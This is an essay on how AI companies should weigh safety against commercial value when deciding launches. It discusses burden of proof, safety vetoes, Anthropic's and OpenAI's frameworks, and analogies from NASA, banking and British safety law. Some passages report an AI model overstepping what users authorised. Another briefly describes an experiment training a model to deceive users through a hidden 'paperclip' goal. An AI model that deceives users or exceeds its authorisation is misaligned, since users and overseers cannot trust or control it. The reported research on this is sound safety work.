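William Saunders, who worked on safety at OpenAI for three years, makes a similar argument in *Principles for the AGI Race*. He holds that nobody should impose significant risks on others without "overwhelming evidence of net benefit". Benefits 10% larger than the risks wouldn't be enough, but benefits ten times larger might be, if the developer is confident that its estimates aren't wrong by a factor of ten and independent reviewers have checked them. He also argues that such decisions should involve people without a conflict of interest,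 not only people with vast amounts of money or power at stake.

An analysis in Just Security criticizes the law for letting companies decide how much risk is acceptable. A careful company and a reckless one could therefore choose very different levels of risk for the same public.

But a test of net benefit has to include benefits. Saunders would prefer a safety argument that shows the risk is acceptably low without appealing to the system's benefits, but he doubts that anyone will understand AI well enough to produce one. He expects developers to need a "safety-benefits analysis" instead, which would count scientific and economic progress and the use of AI to reduce other risks.

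A patient waiting for a new drug is also an outsider, so the argument supports a mission-only rule, or a weighing rule that counts everyone's harm, more than a safety-only rule. Saunders's real worry seems to be that companies will write the analysis themselves, to justify decisions they already want to make.

### Who has to prove what

Safety tests are often inconclusive. Suppose testers use a product 300 times without an accident. If accidents happened once in every 100 uses, the testers would still have about a 5% chance of seeing none, so they can't confidently claim that the product is much safer than that. To show with the same confidence that accidents happen less than once in 1,000 uses, they would need about 3,000 uses without an accident. After only 300, a company that requires proof that the product meets the 1-in-1,000 standard would delay the launch, while one that requires proof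 that the product is dangerous would go ahead.

Critics of how companies make these decisions argue that pressure to launch shifts the burden of proof from those who want to launch to those who object. Every gap in the evidence then counts in favour of launching. A reviewer who must ignore commercial value has less reason to let the burden shift, so the company should give the decision to such a reviewer.

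The usual example is the Columbia space shuttle accident. After a piece of foam hit the shuttle's wing during launch, managers wanted engineers to prove that the damage was dangerous, according to Human Factors 101's *Space Shuttle Columbia*. Foam had been falling off shuttles for 20 years, and Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld write that the programme treated past success as a reason to accept more risk. NASA had granted waivers for 3,222 critical components, and more than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. The accident's investigators wanted an independent authority to control such waivers because, as board member Stephen Turcotte said in an article by Warwick, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins".

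David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches, criticised "iterative deployment" after resigning in 2026. Under this approach, OpenAI releases a system and strengthens its safeguards as problems emerge. Robinson wrote that "the time for trial and error is over", as reported in The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* quotes his argument that AI companies work with far less "redundancy and rigor" than the nuclear power industry does, although permanently losing control of an AI could do much more harm than a meltdown.

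With iterative deployment, millions of users will find flaws that a small team of testers would miss, and Altman has treated early release as the best way to uncover them. But this approach discovers dangers by exposing the public to them, which is reasonable only while the mistakes are small enough to fix.

The same question comes up when governments want to stop a company. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin criticises a draft federal bill that Anthropic has been circulating. To halt the training of a model, the US government would have to convince a court that the risk was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work. The order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove its whole case again to renew it. Wiblin is campaigning for more pressure on AI companies, and there are good reasons to make a government justify shutting down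 someone's work. But under this bill, training could continue if the evidence was inconclusive.

Putting the burden of proof on the company doesn't settle how much proof is enough, and no product is free of risk. Saunders ranks kinds of evidence from a mathematical proof, which he considers impossible for AI, down to "vibes". Extensive testing that tries and fails to bring out dangerous behaviour falls in the middle. Patching a specific danger without understanding its cause ranks lower, and he considers it unacceptable when the possible harm is catastrophic.

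### Rules that give way to large profits

If a company lets profit justify risk, it can justify the greatest risks for its most profitable products. In AI, the most capable models are likely to be both the most profitable and the most dangerous. A safety rule that takes commercial value into account is therefore most likely to fail for the most dangerous models. A company that wants to avoid this has to decide in advance that profit cannot justify risk.

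A decider who weighs expected harm against value would refuse a 1-in-1,000 chance of the worked example's $50bn accident for a product worth $40m, because the expected harm is $50m. The same decider would accept a 1-in-10 chance for a product worth $6bn, because the expected harm is $5bn. Someone who favours weighing might call this the right answer if the figures are right, but the company would be estimating the risk itself, with $6bn depending on the result.

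Saunders saw a version of this dispute at OpenAI. The first draft of its Preparedness Framework didn't say whether the company would release a model that it knew posed a "Critical" risk, which included threats to all of humanity. A senior executive asked, in effect, whether people couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several colleagues argued for a promise not to release "High" or "Critical" models unless OpenAI could reduce the risk, and OpenAI made that promise. Saunders remained uncomfortable because the chief executive would decide whether a model had become safe enough and could override the Safety Advisory Group.

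This kind of promise is hard to keep when the company that made it can rewrite it. OpenAI's current framework lets it relax safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without them, and Anthropic has dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. The commitment argument therefore supports rules that the company's leaders can't easily change, and a safety team they appoint may not be enough.

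Giving safety total priority has worked at least once. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme makes sure submarines don't flood and can recover if they do. Leveson and colleagues found that the Navy hadn't lost a submarine to a failure of hull integrity in the programme's 45 years. They knew of no other organisation that had clearly succeeded in putting safety first in this way.

The Navy's SUBSAFE programme would be hard for an AI company to copy. It covers one kind of accident, and a flooded submarine is useless for any mission, so safety rarely conflicts with the Navy's other goals. Unlike an AI company, the Navy doesn't have to make a profit or worry about a competitor putting it out of business. An AI company might get closer to SUBSAFE's conditions by giving absolute priority to preventing a short list of catastrophes, rather than to everything its safety staff work on.

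Leveson and colleagues treat safety in most organisations as a constraint on how the organisation pursues its mission, and they reject the idea that it should simply come first. Somebody has to decide how tight the constraint should be, so safety engineers like Leveson support the independence this position requires, but not a rule that forbids all trade-offs.

### Several vetoes instead of one

A company could give several reviewers a veto, in case one of them might give way. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, proposed this for the four groups in OpenAI's original procedure: the Preparedness team that tested models, the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and the board. All four would have to approve a risky deployment, and each would have a "big red button" to halt things in an emergency. A group could still disagree with a decision without vetoing it.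 Akash Wasil, in *OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework: Praise & Recommendations*, suggested giving vetoes to the advisory group's chair and the head of the Preparedness team. Wasil argued that if either saw an unacceptable chance of catastrophe, that would be a good reason to stop, even if the chief executive disagreed.

Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of the launches that the company should stop and blocks 10% of those it should allow. Four independent reviewers would all miss a dangerous launch less than 1% of the time, but at least one of them would block a good launch 34% of the time. This trade-off is attractive if releasing a dangerous product could be catastrophic and blocking a safe one means a few weeks' delay. It is much less attractive for ordinary products.

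Real reviewers wouldn't be independent, because they would read the same test results and most of them would work for the same chief executive. Engineers have a similar problem with backup parts. The space shuttle Challenger had a second seal in each booster joint in case the first failed, but on its last flight, in 1986, the first seal's failure led the second to fail. Leveson and colleagues add that having a backup had made managers overconfident about launching in cold weather. A board that knows three other groups have approved a model might become overconfident too.

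A commenter on Wasil's post pointed out that a company may choose someone less cautious or less perceptive for a safety role if the role comes with a veto. The company might then be safer with a perceptive adviser who has to persuade people than with a veto holder who never notices a problem.

Giving people a veto is safest when stopping is harmless. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing, because the plane can usually go round again without endangering anyone. At a busy airport, however, a pilot who aborts a landing may fly towards a plane taking off from another runway. Delaying an AI model usually seems closer to aborting a carrier landing, though a model that fixes dangerous software flaws might be an exception.

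OpenAI adopted neither proposal. In August 2026 it disbanded the Preparedness team, one of the proposed veto holders, and distributed its work among other teams, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI safety employee quits, calls for nuclear-level AI safeguards*.

### Safety staff have interests of their own

Safety staff aren't neutral either. A safety officer who approves a product that kills people may never work in the field again, while one who blocks a good product may never hear about the people it would have helped. Safety staff also gain jobs and influence when their department grows. If the company gives them a veto and tells them to ignore a product's value, they may block far too much.

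This kind of suspicion has a history at NASA. In 1995 the Kraft report, a review of the shuttle programme, recommended cutting back safety and quality work, and dismissed people who raised concerns as part of a "safety shield conspiracy". Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld write that budget cuts at times left a whole NASA centre with a single system safety engineer. The loss of Columbia suggests that safety staff had too little power rather than too much, though it doesn't show that the report was wrong about anyone's motives.

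Defenders of a veto can reply that safety staff also have strong reasons to approve launches, because they depend on the company for their salaries, shares and promotions. When Saunders left OpenAI, departing employees had to sign agreements that put shares worth millions of dollars at risk if they criticised the company. OpenAI has since taken steps to undo this. Saunders pointed out that the company could have used the old arrangement to fire a dissenting member of the Safety Advisory Group and then press that person to keep quiet.

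In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. One of them, Mikita Balesni, believes they were fired for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni worry that the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to speak. Saunders also thinks people who have worked hard to make something safe struggle to think critically about what could still go wrong.

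The reply is convincing about today's safety staff, who mostly face pressure to approve launches. It is less convincing about staff with the secure jobs and final veto that the position calls for, because those protections would remove much of that pressure but not the fear of blame.

### What a separate team can know

A safety team that stays out of business discussions may not learn enough to do its job. It needs to know who will use a product, how many users it will have and when it will launch, and people often settle these questions in meetings about sales. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld report that NASA had isolated its safety engineers from the engineers who designed the shuttle. In committee meetings, the safety engineers had to either approve other people's analysis or argue against colleagues who almost always had more information.

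A safety team can ignore commercial value without this kind of isolation. It can attend a meeting about a product, for example, without giving the product's revenue any weight. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld want safety engineers to be independent of project managers but not of engineering, with direct access to decision-makers and to most other parts of the organisation.

Letting the business side into safety meetings is riskier. In 1981 NASA set up a panel, chaired and staffed by its safety organisations, to review hazards on the shuttle. The shuttle programme first asked for advisers on the panel, then for members, and its representatives gradually took leading roles. By 2000 they outnumbered the safety engineers, and one of them chaired the panel. An uproar stopped a proposal to take away the safety engineers' votes. The programme's staff could have kept giving the panel information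 without having votes.

A product's value is also hard to separate from its safety. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it didn't reliably stay within what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told CBS News that there is a trade-off between staying within those limits and avoiding "laziness" when a model meets an obstacle. A safety team can't judge that trade-off without knowing what customers use the model for.

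A company could share this sort of information while withholding revenue forecasts. But many safety staff at AI companies own shares in their employer, so they know even without a forecast that a successful launch could make them richer.

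## The case for weighing value in every launch decision

People who want companies to weigh value think that whoever decides on a launch should always compare the harm it may do with the good it may do. They accept that a launch can be too dangerous to go ahead, but they think nobody should be able to block one by pointing to the harm alone. On this view, safety staff can advise, object and escalate, but the decision belongs to someone who has to consider both the harm and the good.

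### Strict priority would stop every launch

If safety has strict priority in a launch decision, the decider prefers whichever of two options has less expected harm, however much more valuable the other is, and compares their value only if their expected harm is equal. Philosophers call this kind of priority "lexical" because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letters matter only if the first letters are the same.

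The safety-only decider in the worked example follows this rule and never launches, because H is zero if the company does nothing. The rule would block a search engine with a one-in-a-billion chance of injuring one person, even if a billion people wanted it. The exception is a product that prevents more harm than it causes, such as a good vaccine, which the rule would require the company to launch even if doing so bankrupted it.

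Hardly anyone who says that safety comes first means that every risk must be avoided. Most have a limit rule in mind, like the one OpenAI applies to its most capable models, under which expected harm must not exceed some maximum, T. Such a rule lets airlines fly and drug companies sell drugs, but no amount of profit justifies exceeding T.

But somebody has to choose T, and it is hard to see how they could do that without considering what the products are worth. In the worked example, a second month of testing costs $15m and cuts the chance of a $50bn accident from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 25,000, which averts $8m of expected harm. A limit of 1 in 10,000 requires that second month, so whoever set it has treated averting a dollar of expected harm as worth at least $1.88. If a third month cut the chance by another factor of five for another $15m, it would avert only $1.6m. The limit doesn't require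 that month, so the same person has treated averting a dollar of expected harm as worth no more than about $9.40. They may never have thought about money, but if cost didn't matter to them, they had no reason to choose 1 in 10,000 over 1 in a million.

Taking T from elsewhere, such as the danger people already accept on the roads, still depends on an earlier weighing of danger against value, because people accept that danger in exchange for being able to drive.

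A company could still weigh value once, when it sets a risk limit, and then apply the limit without exceptions. Supporters of weighing value in every launch decision reply that a fixed limit treats very different products alike. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, a company would have to withhold a medical tool that saves thousands of lives if its risk were 1 in 9,900, but could sell a novelty toy with a risk of 1 in 10,100. Whether that is worse than letting people argue for exceptions depends on how well they weigh value against risk when a launch is waiting.

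Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. These are benefits "to the world", a much narrower category than whatever is good for Anthropic.

### Delay has victims too

Suppose an AI tool for hospitals would save 1,200 lives a year, but launching it now carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that kills 50,000 people. Another month of testing would cut the chance to 1 in 5,000. Waiting would prevent 40 expected deaths from the accident, but 100 patients the tool would have saved would die. The company should launch now. If the tool saved only 240 lives a year, the delay would lead to 20 patient deaths, and the company should wait. A reviewer who considered only the accident would wait in both cases. This comparison weighs lives against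 lives, so the usual complaint about putting profit before people doesn't apply.

Drug approval is the standard real-world example, and critics have long accused regulators of being too cautious. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European approval process. He blames this partly on regulators' assumption that most candidates don't work or have serious safety problems. He expects AI to produce many more drugs, and better ones, and wants regulators to prepare to accept AI predictions of toxicity in place of some animal tests once the predictions are good enough.

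Amodei worries that regulators will be too slow with the medicines AI helps to invent, but he wants a government agency to be able to block the release of a dangerous AI model. Someone who weighs benefits can reach different answers for different products.

Weighing value doesn't always favour release, either. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons also block many legitimate requests from biologists, and competitors advertise that their models are more permissive. Anthropic considered the effect on biologists and kept the filters, though Amodei calls the situation "very painful" in a reply to critics that appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

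Considering benefits can also lead a company to a better option than simply approving or rejecting a launch. In February 2026, Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models, which were unusually good at finding flaws in software. Releasing them to everyone would have helped attackers, but withholding them would have left defenders without a useful tool. Anthropic gave them to a limited group of partners for defensive work, then released them generally in June, when it had stronger safeguards. A reviewer who is allowed to consider only harm has less reason to look for an arrangement like this.

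One of three good replies to the argument from delay is that some harms are permanent. A delayed product still arrives, whereas a catastrophe that kills most people also destroys every future benefit. This reply matters a great deal for the worst risks from AI, but it doesn't help much with ordinary ones, because the death of a patient during a delay is permanent too.

Many people also think that killing someone is worse than failing to save them, which is a reason to give accident victims extra weight. In the hospital example, an accidental death would have to count 2.5 times as much as a death from delay to justify waiting. Someone who wants the company to wait no matter how many patients die in the meantime is again defending strict priority.

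The strongest objection to weighing a product's value is that the seller usually estimates it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the company's leaders write that AI is already helping to find treatments and defend against cyberattacks, and that it is "imperative" to keep building smarter systems. They may be right, but they have a financial interest in that conclusion. Revenue is harder to exaggerate. Customers who pay $200m for a product presumably expect at least $200m of benefit, so sales give a rough minimum for what users gain. But if those customers would otherwise have bought something similar from a competitor, most of that benefit isn't new.

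### The mission needs money and good models

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build a company that put safety first, but they decided it also had to build some of the most advanced models in the world. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* (2023) describes an experiment that shows why. Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger was training a version of the company's model Claude to deceive its users by giving it a secret aim to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He wanted to see whether standard training methods would remove the deception. An experiment like this is informative only if the model is capable enough to deceive people well, and such models are expensive to train.

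The other reason is influence. Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which one company shows that it can build AI responsibly and others have to match it. In his reply to critics, he says this works far better if the company is at the frontier. Anthropic can reasonably claim to have done this once. It published its safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months, and governments later drew on these frameworks when writing laws. Amodei adds that Anthropic played a key role in passing California's SB 53 and argued for a stronger version of it.

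This record supports a weaker conclusion than Amodei draws. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it published the first framework, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, and $380 billion by February 2026. It therefore made its most imitated contribution to safety when it was worth about 1% of its later value. A company may need a competitive model to have influence, but that doesn't mean it needs to win or that every launch matters.

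Others doubt that a careful company's presence at the frontier helps at all. The commentator Liron Shapira argued in a debate that Anthropic's building AI "makes it okay for anybody to build AI" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). If Shapira is right, the race to the top also draws more companies into building AI.

The bigger problem is that a company can use this argument to excuse any launch. Every successful product brings in revenue, and the company can always say that some of it pays for safety, so it should have to say how much. Suppose the company in the worked example spends a tenth of its revenue on safety research. Waiting a month would cost that research $1.5m and avert $40m of expected harm. The research budget is a good reason to launch immediately only if each dollar of research averts more than about $27 of harm. That is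 possible, because research that prevented a catastrophe would be extraordinarily valuable. But a company that relies on this argument should be able to give its own figures and describe a launch that it would refuse even if it lost its position as a result.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause the development or release of any model for which it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic explained in the new policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would "set the pace". The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could be less safe as a result. Anthropic acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

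When Anthropic (2026) announced the change, it also described three practical difficulties. First, its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had reached a dangerous level. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that it was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards that future models would need. The research organisation RAND had judged that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

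The old promise may also have discouraged honesty. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that declaring a model dangerous would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to do so. In any industry, a limit has this weakness if it burdens a company only after somebody admits to reaching it.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations that involve "highly capable" models, which it defines for now as models that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. It will delay if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain the risk of catastrophe, it will also delay until its own protections are as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if the race is close and even one competitor is careless,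 which is when the pressure to launch is likely to be greatest.

The new policy does add one check. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the decisions, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the Risk Report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose. The trustees can therefore reject the argument that a rival would do it anyway. But Anthropic doesn't issue a Risk Report for every model, so the trustees don't get to approve every launch. Anthropic may also include its "ability to contribute to AI safety research and policy development" among the benefits in such a report, so revenue can still count indirectly.

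Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first but later viewed it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic very likely to pause, and the old policy's exception for careless competitors had always made the promise conditional. They think admitting this is better than leaving in place a promise the company wouldn't honour. Still, they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have caused a scandal, but publishing a report that admits the risk is too high probably won't. A real pause would also have shown governments that Anthropic was serious about its warnings.

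Other critics were harsher. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself, according to the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. Tech Trenches accepts Anthropic's reasoning but finds the change more worrying than if it had been hypocritical, because the industry's strongest promise disappeared without anyone having to lie.

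### "Not a safe AI company"

The dispute resumed on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, when the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement that concluded "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* lists the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow among the signatories. Some signatories want to slow AI down and others want to speed it up. They accused Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win over investors and employees while retreating from its commitments. The share sale raised $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

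The petitioners' main complaint concerned recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Anthropic has warned that this could escape human control. In The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), one signatory, the physicist Max Tegmark, said that Anthropic's leaders privately boast to investors that it is their "competitive advantage". Anthropic made a similar point publicly in its filing for the share sale, which described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next.

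Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, gave a more sympathetic account of how this happens. He said staff understand the risks well but are "locked in a race to get ..." because they believe no competitor would be as responsible (Fortune, 2026). People who believe this can approve one launch after another in good faith.

Amodei had answered similar criticism in October. He listed decisions from the past year that he said had cost Anthropic a lot of money, including the biology filters, the delay to Mythos and its refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control. The delay to Mythos is good evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue for safety, particularly since most of the delay came after the company dropped its promise to pause. But Amodei also says the delay probably used up much of a several-month lead. So Anthropic delayed while it was ahead, which is one of the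 situations in which its policy still promises a delay. Nobody outside the company knows what it would do with a dangerous model if a competitor were one week behind.

Exame's *A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura* (2026) notes that the statement isn't a technical assessment of Anthropic's models. Nor does the statement prove that any particular launch was wrong. Its signatories have a stronger case when they object that Anthropic asks the public to trust its judgement after removing the promise that would have limited it.

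### A rival may launch anyway

If a competitor is about to release an equally dangerous product, a company that holds back may lose its customers without making anybody safer. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave this reason for the February change, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* adds that the chief executives of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

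The worked example, where waiting a month costs $15m and averts $40m of expected harm, shows how much this can change a decision. Suppose that if a rival launches, the same harm will occur whether or not the company waits. If the chance of a rival launching is 50%, waiting averts only $20m, and the company should still wait. Above 62.5%, waiting averts less than $15m, and the company should launch. So an executive who wants to launch can accept the safety team's estimate of the danger and argue that a rival is likely enough to launch. The safety team knows little about a rival's plans.

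The competitor can reason the same way. If each company launches because it expects the other to, both expectations prove correct, and the public bears a risk that neither company would have imposed alone.

This argument is also in tension with the one about delay, so a company can't rely fully on both. If a rival is about to offer an equally good product, users lose little when the company holds its own back. If no rival is close, users may lose a lot, but then nobody else will cause the harm.

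Companies sometimes slow down alone. OpenAI says it paused training its most capable models in autumn 2026 without knowing whether other companies had similar standards, and that the pause hurt its competitive position. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). These delays are too short to show how much a company would lose from a year-long pause.

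### Rules that would bind every company

The obvious answer to the problem of rivals is a rule that applies to all of them. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They didn't ask for a pause. By the end of November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and a panel in California had made more specific proposals.

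Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed on November 22 that developers agree not to build models beyond a common limit until they can better understand and monitor them. Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* reported that he did not specify the first limit or a date. Eight days later, Altman and Brockman proposed a series of thresholds, each of which companies could pass only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. They would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare across companies and miss some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also did not say who would enforce the limits.

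Anthropic's draft federal bill is clearer on enforcement. An independent evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would then take the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to order a halt. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reported that the danger would have to threaten more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion of damage, and that no other federal agency could order a halt. Mowshowitz doubts that the bill is better than nothing, because it would override a good deal of state law.

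The California panel that Governor Gavin Newsom set up wants state officials to be able to order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported that the panel also wants the state to license auditors and consider assigning them to companies instead of letting companies hire them. Rif Saurous, who works for the evaluator METR, told state senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. Companies would have to report serious incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

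Companies have their own reasons for proposing rules. Experts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) think calls for caution can also increase a company's political influence and reassure investors. These motives don't make the proposals bad. Williams and Freund argue more convincingly that if Anthropic really believes only collective action will work, it should push harder for strong regulation than it has.

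A binding rule would take away much of the excuse that rivals provide, at least among the companies it covers. But the regulator or judge would then have to decide how to weigh harm against value. The powers in the Anthropic and California proposals are for emergencies, so companies would still decide most launches themselves.

### Who answers for the decision

Warren Buffett, who ran the investment company Berkshire Hathaway, wrote to its shareholders that "a CEO must not delegate risk control". If Berkshire ever got into trouble, he said, it would be his fault and not that of a risk committee or a chief risk officer. Governance Intelligence's *Missing the target* (2010) quotes the letter and argues that it is the chief executive who decides which risks the company takes, keeps their total within bounds and creates a culture in which people care about risk. A chief risk officer can challenge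 bad decisions and give the board unbiased advice, but appointing one as a scapegoat or for show does harm.

A final veto can weaken responsibility. The product team may stop looking for dangers because that is now the safety team's job. The safety team can refuse a launch without having to find another way to fund the company or help its users. If the product fails, each team can blame the other, whereas responsibility is clear when the chief executive makes the decision.

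This works better for Berkshire than for an AI company. Buffett had almost all of his fortune in Berkshire's shares, and the risks he wrote about fell mainly on its shareholders. If an AI model helps someone start an epidemic, most of the victims will be strangers. No chief executive could compensate them, and accepting the blame afterwards would do very little for them.

A chief executive can be responsible for a decision without making it alone. They can answer for a company's safety by giving someone else the power to stop a launch, just as a head of government can answer for what the overseers of an independent central bank do without setting interest rates. But Buffett's argument rules out a chief executive who says that safety is the safety team's problem. It is also a reason to be wary of risk officers who work closely with the business, since some at banks came to adopt the business's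 profit goals.

### Which kind of value the arguments support

The argument about victims of delay is the best reason to weigh the benefit to users. It is not a reason to count investors' profit, although sales can be rough evidence of what users gain. The argument against strict priority shows that somebody has to weigh harm against something, but it fits equally well with counting users' benefit, profit or both.

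The argument about funding the mission supports weighing only the revenue that pays for safety research or keeps the company influential enough to improve how others behave, not the revenue that goes to shareholders. The argument about rivals supports counting less of the harm, which in practice helps profit because a company can then release something it would otherwise have held back. Buffett's argument is about who should decide, and it favours profit only to the extent that chief executives answer to investors.

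None of these arguments shows that investors' profit, for its own sake, can justify endangering outsiders. Someone could accept nearly all of them and still support OpenAI's mission-only rule, provided the company had to show which of its revenue served the mission.

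## Limits set in advance and vetoes that can be overruled

As a compromise between the two positions, a company can weigh value against harm when it writes its launch rules, then ignore value, or give it much less weight, when it applies those rules to a product. The rules are written long before any particular launch, when nobody knows which product they will hold back, so nobody has much reason to skew the numbers.

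Banks, British employers and software companies all use some version of limits set in advance. A veto that a senior person can overrule is a looser version, because people can still consider the launch's value on the day, but overruling the veto has a downside for whoever insists on it.

### Risk appetite in banks

A bank's risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk that its board is willing to take to make a profit. The board might decide that the bank should lose no more than $500m in the worst year out of twenty. Managers divide that total into limits for each business, such as a maximum for loans to property developers. Lenders and traders choose their own deals within the limits, while the risk function measures the risk they have taken and objects when someone exceeds a limit.

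The board considers profit when it sets the limits, and lenders consider it when they choose between deals within those limits. The risk function doesn't have to consider profit when it checks whether a loan is within the limits. A lender can't justify going $10m over the limit by saying that the loan is very profitable, because every lender could say that.

The European Banking Authority, which writes guidelines for banks across the European Union, lets each bank decide whether its head of risk has a veto. Under its 2021 guidelines on internal governance, the head of risk should be able to challenge any decision, and the bank should document the grounds for an objection. A bank may add a veto over decisions made below its management body, such as approving a loan or setting a limit. It should then specify what the veto covers, how people can escalate or appeal, and what part the management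 body plays.

The management body includes the bank's top executives as well as its outside directors, so this veto would not apply to decisions they make together. At an AI company where the chief executive approves launches, a veto modeled on the EBA's might therefore cover only less important launches.

The guidelines are stricter about new products. The risk function takes part in approving them and can require a change to an existing product to go through the same approval process. This stops a business unit from avoiding a review by calling a new product an update. The EBA's *Consultation Paper on draft amended Guidelines on internal governance* (2025) proposes revisions but keeps separate sections on the head of risk, material changes and unapproved exposures.

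Limits like these protect a bank from a lender's enthusiasm for one deal, but they depend on a measurement, and people can change how they measure. In January 2012, a JPMorgan investment unit exceeded its limit on value at risk, an estimate of how much it might lose in a day. The bank temporarily raised the limit, then adopted a new model that cut the unit's reported risk by about half. The unit's trades, which the press called the "London Whale", later lost about $6bn. Loan officers have also gamed thresholds on a smaller scale.

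### Gross disproportion in British safety law

British safety law instead decides in advance how heavily safety counts against cost. Employers must reduce risks as far as is "reasonably practicable". The main authority on what this means is *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about whether a mine's owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal held that an owner must compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. According to *ALARP "at a glance"*, a page by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the owner can forgo a precaution only by showing that this burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

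The regulator expresses this as a disproportion factor. According to UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's approach, a company may leave out a safeguard if the safeguard's cost divided by its benefit is greater than the factor.

Suppose a safeguard costs $300m and removes $40m of expected harm. It fails a plain cost test, because the company would spend $7.50 to avert each dollar of harm. If the disproportion factor is 10, the company must still pay for it, because only a cost above $400m would be grossly disproportionate. With a factor of 3, the limit is $120m, so the company could leave the safeguard out. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* also deducts any gains to the company from the safeguard's cost. If this one saved the company $50m in repairs, its cost would count as $250m.

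The same test can set how long a company should delay a launch. In the worked example, each month of testing costs $15m and divides the chance of a $50bn accident by five.

| Month of testing | Chance of an accident afterwards | Expected harm averted | Cost per dollar averted | Plain cost test | Limit of 1 in 10,000 | Disproportion factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 in 5,000 | $40m | $0.38 | Wait | Wait | Wait |
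| Second | 1 in 25,000 | $8m | $1.88 | Launch | Wait | Wait |
| Third | 1 in 125,000 | $1.6m | $9.38 | Launch | Launch | Wait |
| Fourth | 1 in 625,000 | $0.32m | $47 | Launch | Launch | Launch |

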